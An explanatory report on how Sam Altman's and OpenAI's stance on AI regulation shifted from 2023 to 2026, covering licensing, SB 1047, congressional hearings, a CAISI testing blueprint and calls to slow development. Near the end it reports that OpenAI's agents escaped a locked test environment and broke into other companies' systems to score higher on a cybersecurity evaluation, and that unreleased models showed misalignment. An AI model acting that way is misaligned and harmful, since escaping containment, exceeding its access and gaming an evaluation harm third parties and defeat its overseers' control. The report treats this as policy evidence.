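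Maya Wiley was concerned about discrimination. In July she had warned Vice President Harris that AI could widen racial, income and gender gaps, and she wanted companies to find and prevent problems before anyone was harmed, as quoted in Skadden Fellowships' *Maya Wiley Urges Vice President Harris to Protect against Discriminatory AI* (2023). In an interview two days after the forum, she spoke of dangers that begin with the models and the people who create them, according to the summary in Audioboom's *Maya Wiley, President and CEO of the Leadership Conference* (2023).

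People who put existential risk first can argue that society has a chance to correct a biased hiring tool but may get no second chance after a catastrophe, while those more concerned with present harms can point to people AI is already hurting and to rules that would help them now. At the eighth forum, Okezue Bell, who ran the youth technology group Fidutam, tried to join the two arguments by suggesting that discrimination and disinformation might "snowball" into much larger risks, so that work on these problems would also help with the larger risks. That is plausible for disinformation, but preventing bias in loan decisions would do little to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

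A legal threshold based on capability would miss many of the harms that Raji, Shuler and Wiley described, because a program can reject job applicants unfairly even if it is far less capable than frontier models. IBM's rules on use would suit those cases better, even though Krishna and the civil rights groups had different interests. Altman aimed his licence at the dangers that worried Musk and had said much less about rules for smaller models.

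The table gives each speaker's position around the time of the forum and the evidence for it.

| Speaker | Position | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Government should lead; some future models may be unsuitable for open release; no recorded remark on licensing | Short quotations in press reports |
| Krishna | Against licensing; regulate risky uses and make companies liable | IBM's published texts; his interviews; one anonymous attendee |
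| Musk | A federal "referee" for AI; risk to civilisation | Comments to reporters; anonymous accounts |
| Zuckerberg | Open release, to be reconsidered near superintelligence | Published prepared remarks |
| Gates | Security worries about open models; AI could help fight hunger | Anonymous accounts; Schumer's account |
| Clark | Security worries about open models | Anonymous accounts |
| Schmidt | Existential risk; $32 billion for innovation | Anonymous account; Chowdhury's comment to reporters |
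| Harris | Meta's open model was unsafe | His own statement; anonymous accounts |
| Pichai | Government role in both innovation and safeguards | Comments to reporters |
| Raji | Address present harms; test AI in the setting where people will use it | Named interviews; anonymous account of her challenge to Musk |
| Shuler | Protect jobs; involve workers early | Excerpt from her remarks; her later speech |
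| Stiehm | Legislation to protect writers | Her union's account |
| Wiley | Prevent discrimination before it does harm | Interviews before and after the forum |

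## Whether Altman's support for licensing lasted

By June 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress not to give any federal agency the power to block a model's release, which licensing requires. The company still wanted mandatory tests and audits, and in July Altman also began to support slowing development. These policies work differently, though people often group them together as support for regulation. Unlike a licence, mandatory testing can leave the decision to release with the company. Voluntary standards bind only the firms that adopt them. A slowdown can come from a law, an agreement among companies or one company acting alone.

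### The Senate roadmap and California's SB 1047

On 15 May 2024, a year after Altman's testimony, the forums led to a report rather than a bill. Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a roadmap of subjects for Senate committees to take up. The senators backed at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence, the sum Schmidt had proposed at the first forum. They did not recommend licensing AI models or creating a new regulator, and they asked committees to work out what circumstances would justify requiring a model to be evaluated before release.

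California came closer to a binding rule. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered very large models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, but not to get a licence. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

OpenAI opposed the bill. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that it would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle the risks of frontier models. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any particular provision. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

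Altman had always proposed a federal scheme, so OpenAI could prefer federal rules without contradicting him. But the bill required audits, which he had asked for in May 2023, and was milder than a licensing requirement. Congress was not close to passing anything comparable, so leaving regulation to it meant having no such rules for some time.

### The May 2025 hearing

Altman next testified to Congress on 8 May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz. The transcript is on Tech Policy Press. Cruz praised the defeat of SB 1047, wrongly calling it "overwhelmingly defeated", and asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI".

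"I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. He said American companies could lose to foreign ones if rules kept them from training on the data they needed, building infrastructure or making the products people wanted. He did not discuss safety tests for the most capable models. Tech Policy Press summarized him as rejecting proposals that would require developers to vet their systems before release, but Cruz had asked about government approval, and a company can vet a model without anyone's permission.

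Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed the federal agency NIST to set standards. Three said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He later added that he was nervous about setting standards too early but did not object to a government body adopting standards the industry had worked out. This was a large retreat on who should be in charge, since in 2023 he had wanted an agency to hold companies to safety standards.

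Altman used the phrase "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" when asked about staying ahead of China. He listed it with infrastructure and entrepreneurship and did not say which rules he had in mind. Senator Brian Schatz then asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no and added that "some policy is good". But he said that, having learned more about how the world works, he was "more afraid that it could go too far".

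Altman's answer to Cruz contradicted the central part of the May 2023 proposal, since a licence is a form of prior approval. Cruz's wording made it easy to say yes, and someone could consistently oppose prior approval for AI in general while supporting licences for a few very powerful models. But Altman did not mention such an exception, even when Schatz gave him a chance to by saying that nobody on the committee was proposing European-style pre-approval. His answer still left room for required tests and audits.

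### Required tests without a veto

In 2026 OpenAI turned to state legislation, though it had resisted SB 1047. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* described a plan that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would lobby states to pass matching laws that could later become the national standard. It supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The first two require developers to publish safety information and report incidents, and the Illinois bill adds third-party audits.

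OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) set out what the company wanted from Congress. The plan gave the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the law would require it to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Large developers would also pay for an independent audit every year, and the federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

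If CAISI found that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company could disagree, publish its reasons and release the model anyway. Under Altman's 2023 proposal, the agency could have refused permission.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) concluded that "mandatory" here comes close to "advisory". She saw merit in preventing a single government censor from blocking a company's release, but objected that publicity and lawsuits cannot undo a catastrophe and that the deadline weakens the rule most when CAISI is busiest. She also warned that Congress might cancel the state laws years before the federal tests were ready. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system in which government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests, so a leading developer still supported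 a veto.

In Washington that week, Altman urged lawmakers to reject pre-release approvals and to fund more testing at the Commerce Department, according to people familiar with his message (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). He objected to giving the tester a veto, but the blueprint would have Congress make the test itself compulsory. It therefore doesn't support Stanciuc's interpretation that Altman was arguing to keep President Trump's new system of government testing voluntary.

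### Support for slowing down

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into other companies' systems while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) named two of the companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Semafor reported that Altman called it "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally". In August OpenAI said that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, were still on hold (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

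Altman returned to Capitol Hill on 29 July. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he supported legislation to slow AI development, but did not quote him saying so. In his quoted remarks, which were milder, he told reporters that he and White House officials had discussed "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", which he thought was in everyone's interest. He also said that OpenAI had helped shape the language of a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies urged Washington to back an international system for slowing development.

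In May 2025 he had wanted regulation that did not slow the industry down, so this was a real change. It did not bring licensing back, although a law on pace would presumably need someone with the power to make a company wait. OpenAI has not explained how such a law would fit with a regulator that cannot stop a release. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that governments should set safety bars for when development should slow or stop, but he did not say who would enforce them.

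Lehane asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" rules covering only the few laboratories with the most capable systems. He endorsed four more California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists compulsory alignment evaluations before deployment among Lehane's requests, but his text mentions such an evaluation only as a step OpenAI had added to its own process for Astra, its newest model.

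In September, Altman said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* that he had expected a "basic framework" after his 2023 testimony. "I thought at that time that Congress was going to do something," he said. He attributed the lack of action to the speed of the technology, the difficulty of regulating the right things without slowing innovation, and the difficulty of getting Congress to do anything big. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves out his own advice to the Senate in May 2025, which was mostly to hold back.

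On 14 September he welcomed a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements for frontier AI", according to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026). He added that OpenAI would start work on slowing down without waiting for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law. OpenAI was already voluntarily writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, before training runs that it expected to increase capability significantly.

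The next day Lehane backed the part of a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require independent audits of the largest AI companies. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the company's first support for such a federal mandate. The proposal was already in the June blueprint, so the new step was endorsing it in a bill. Independent audits are one part of Altman's original plan that lasted.

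### Competing explanations

Some critics think commercial interest explains OpenAI's positions. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported complaints about Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund had lobbied against the New York congressional candidate who wrote the RAISE Act. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, accused OpenAI of using intimidation to weaken SB 53 while legislators debated it. Lehane now lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported.

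The timing somewhat supports this explanation. OpenAI proposed a strict rule in 2023, when no bill was close to passing, and opposed a milder one in 2024, when California was about to act. Its 2026 plan would also replace several state laws with one federal law and leave release decisions with the company. But OpenAI has accepted rules that would cost it money, and Calvin told Politico he was pleasantly surprised that it endorsed the audits in Illinois. Another weakness is that the explanation could fit both OpenAI's support for licensing and its later reversal. Critics said in 2023 that licensing would protect OpenAI from competitors. If they were right, dropping it went against the company's interest, unless that interest had changed. It may have changed, since by 2025 OpenAI had more than 500 million weekly users and could lose more from a delayed release.

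A changed political climate better explains Altman's position at the 2025 hearing. Axios (2025) had reported in March that leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and competition with China, now that Trump was president. Microsoft's Brad Smith also changed position, praising the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework in September 2023 but warning against "pre-approval requirements" at the 2025 hearing. Because both companies moved in the same direction, a shared cause is more likely than a private change of mind at either one.

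Politics cannot explain everything, because OpenAI opposed SB 1047 while Biden was still president. In June 2026 it also went further than the White House by asking for compulsory evaluations by a civilian body. Trump's order made testing voluntary and, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks. Altman still publicly supported the order.

OpenAI says that the evidence about risk changed. Lehane wrote that a "recent jump in capabilities" had led the company to back some California bills it had not endorsed before. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman said in August that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they pursued goals in ways their developers did not intend. This explanation fits his support for slowing down, which came days after the July break-in, and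 OpenAI's pause in training suggests that the alarm was genuine. The break-in cannot explain the blueprint's call for compulsory tests, which came seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the incident, though earlier advances may have contributed.

By the reasoning Altman gave in 2023, later evidence of danger strengthened the case for licences, so it is an even poorer explanation for abandoning them. He had reserved licensing for much more capable future systems and wanted tests for models that could escape a developer's computers. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment, and Astra was the first model the company had placed at its "critical" level for cyber capability.
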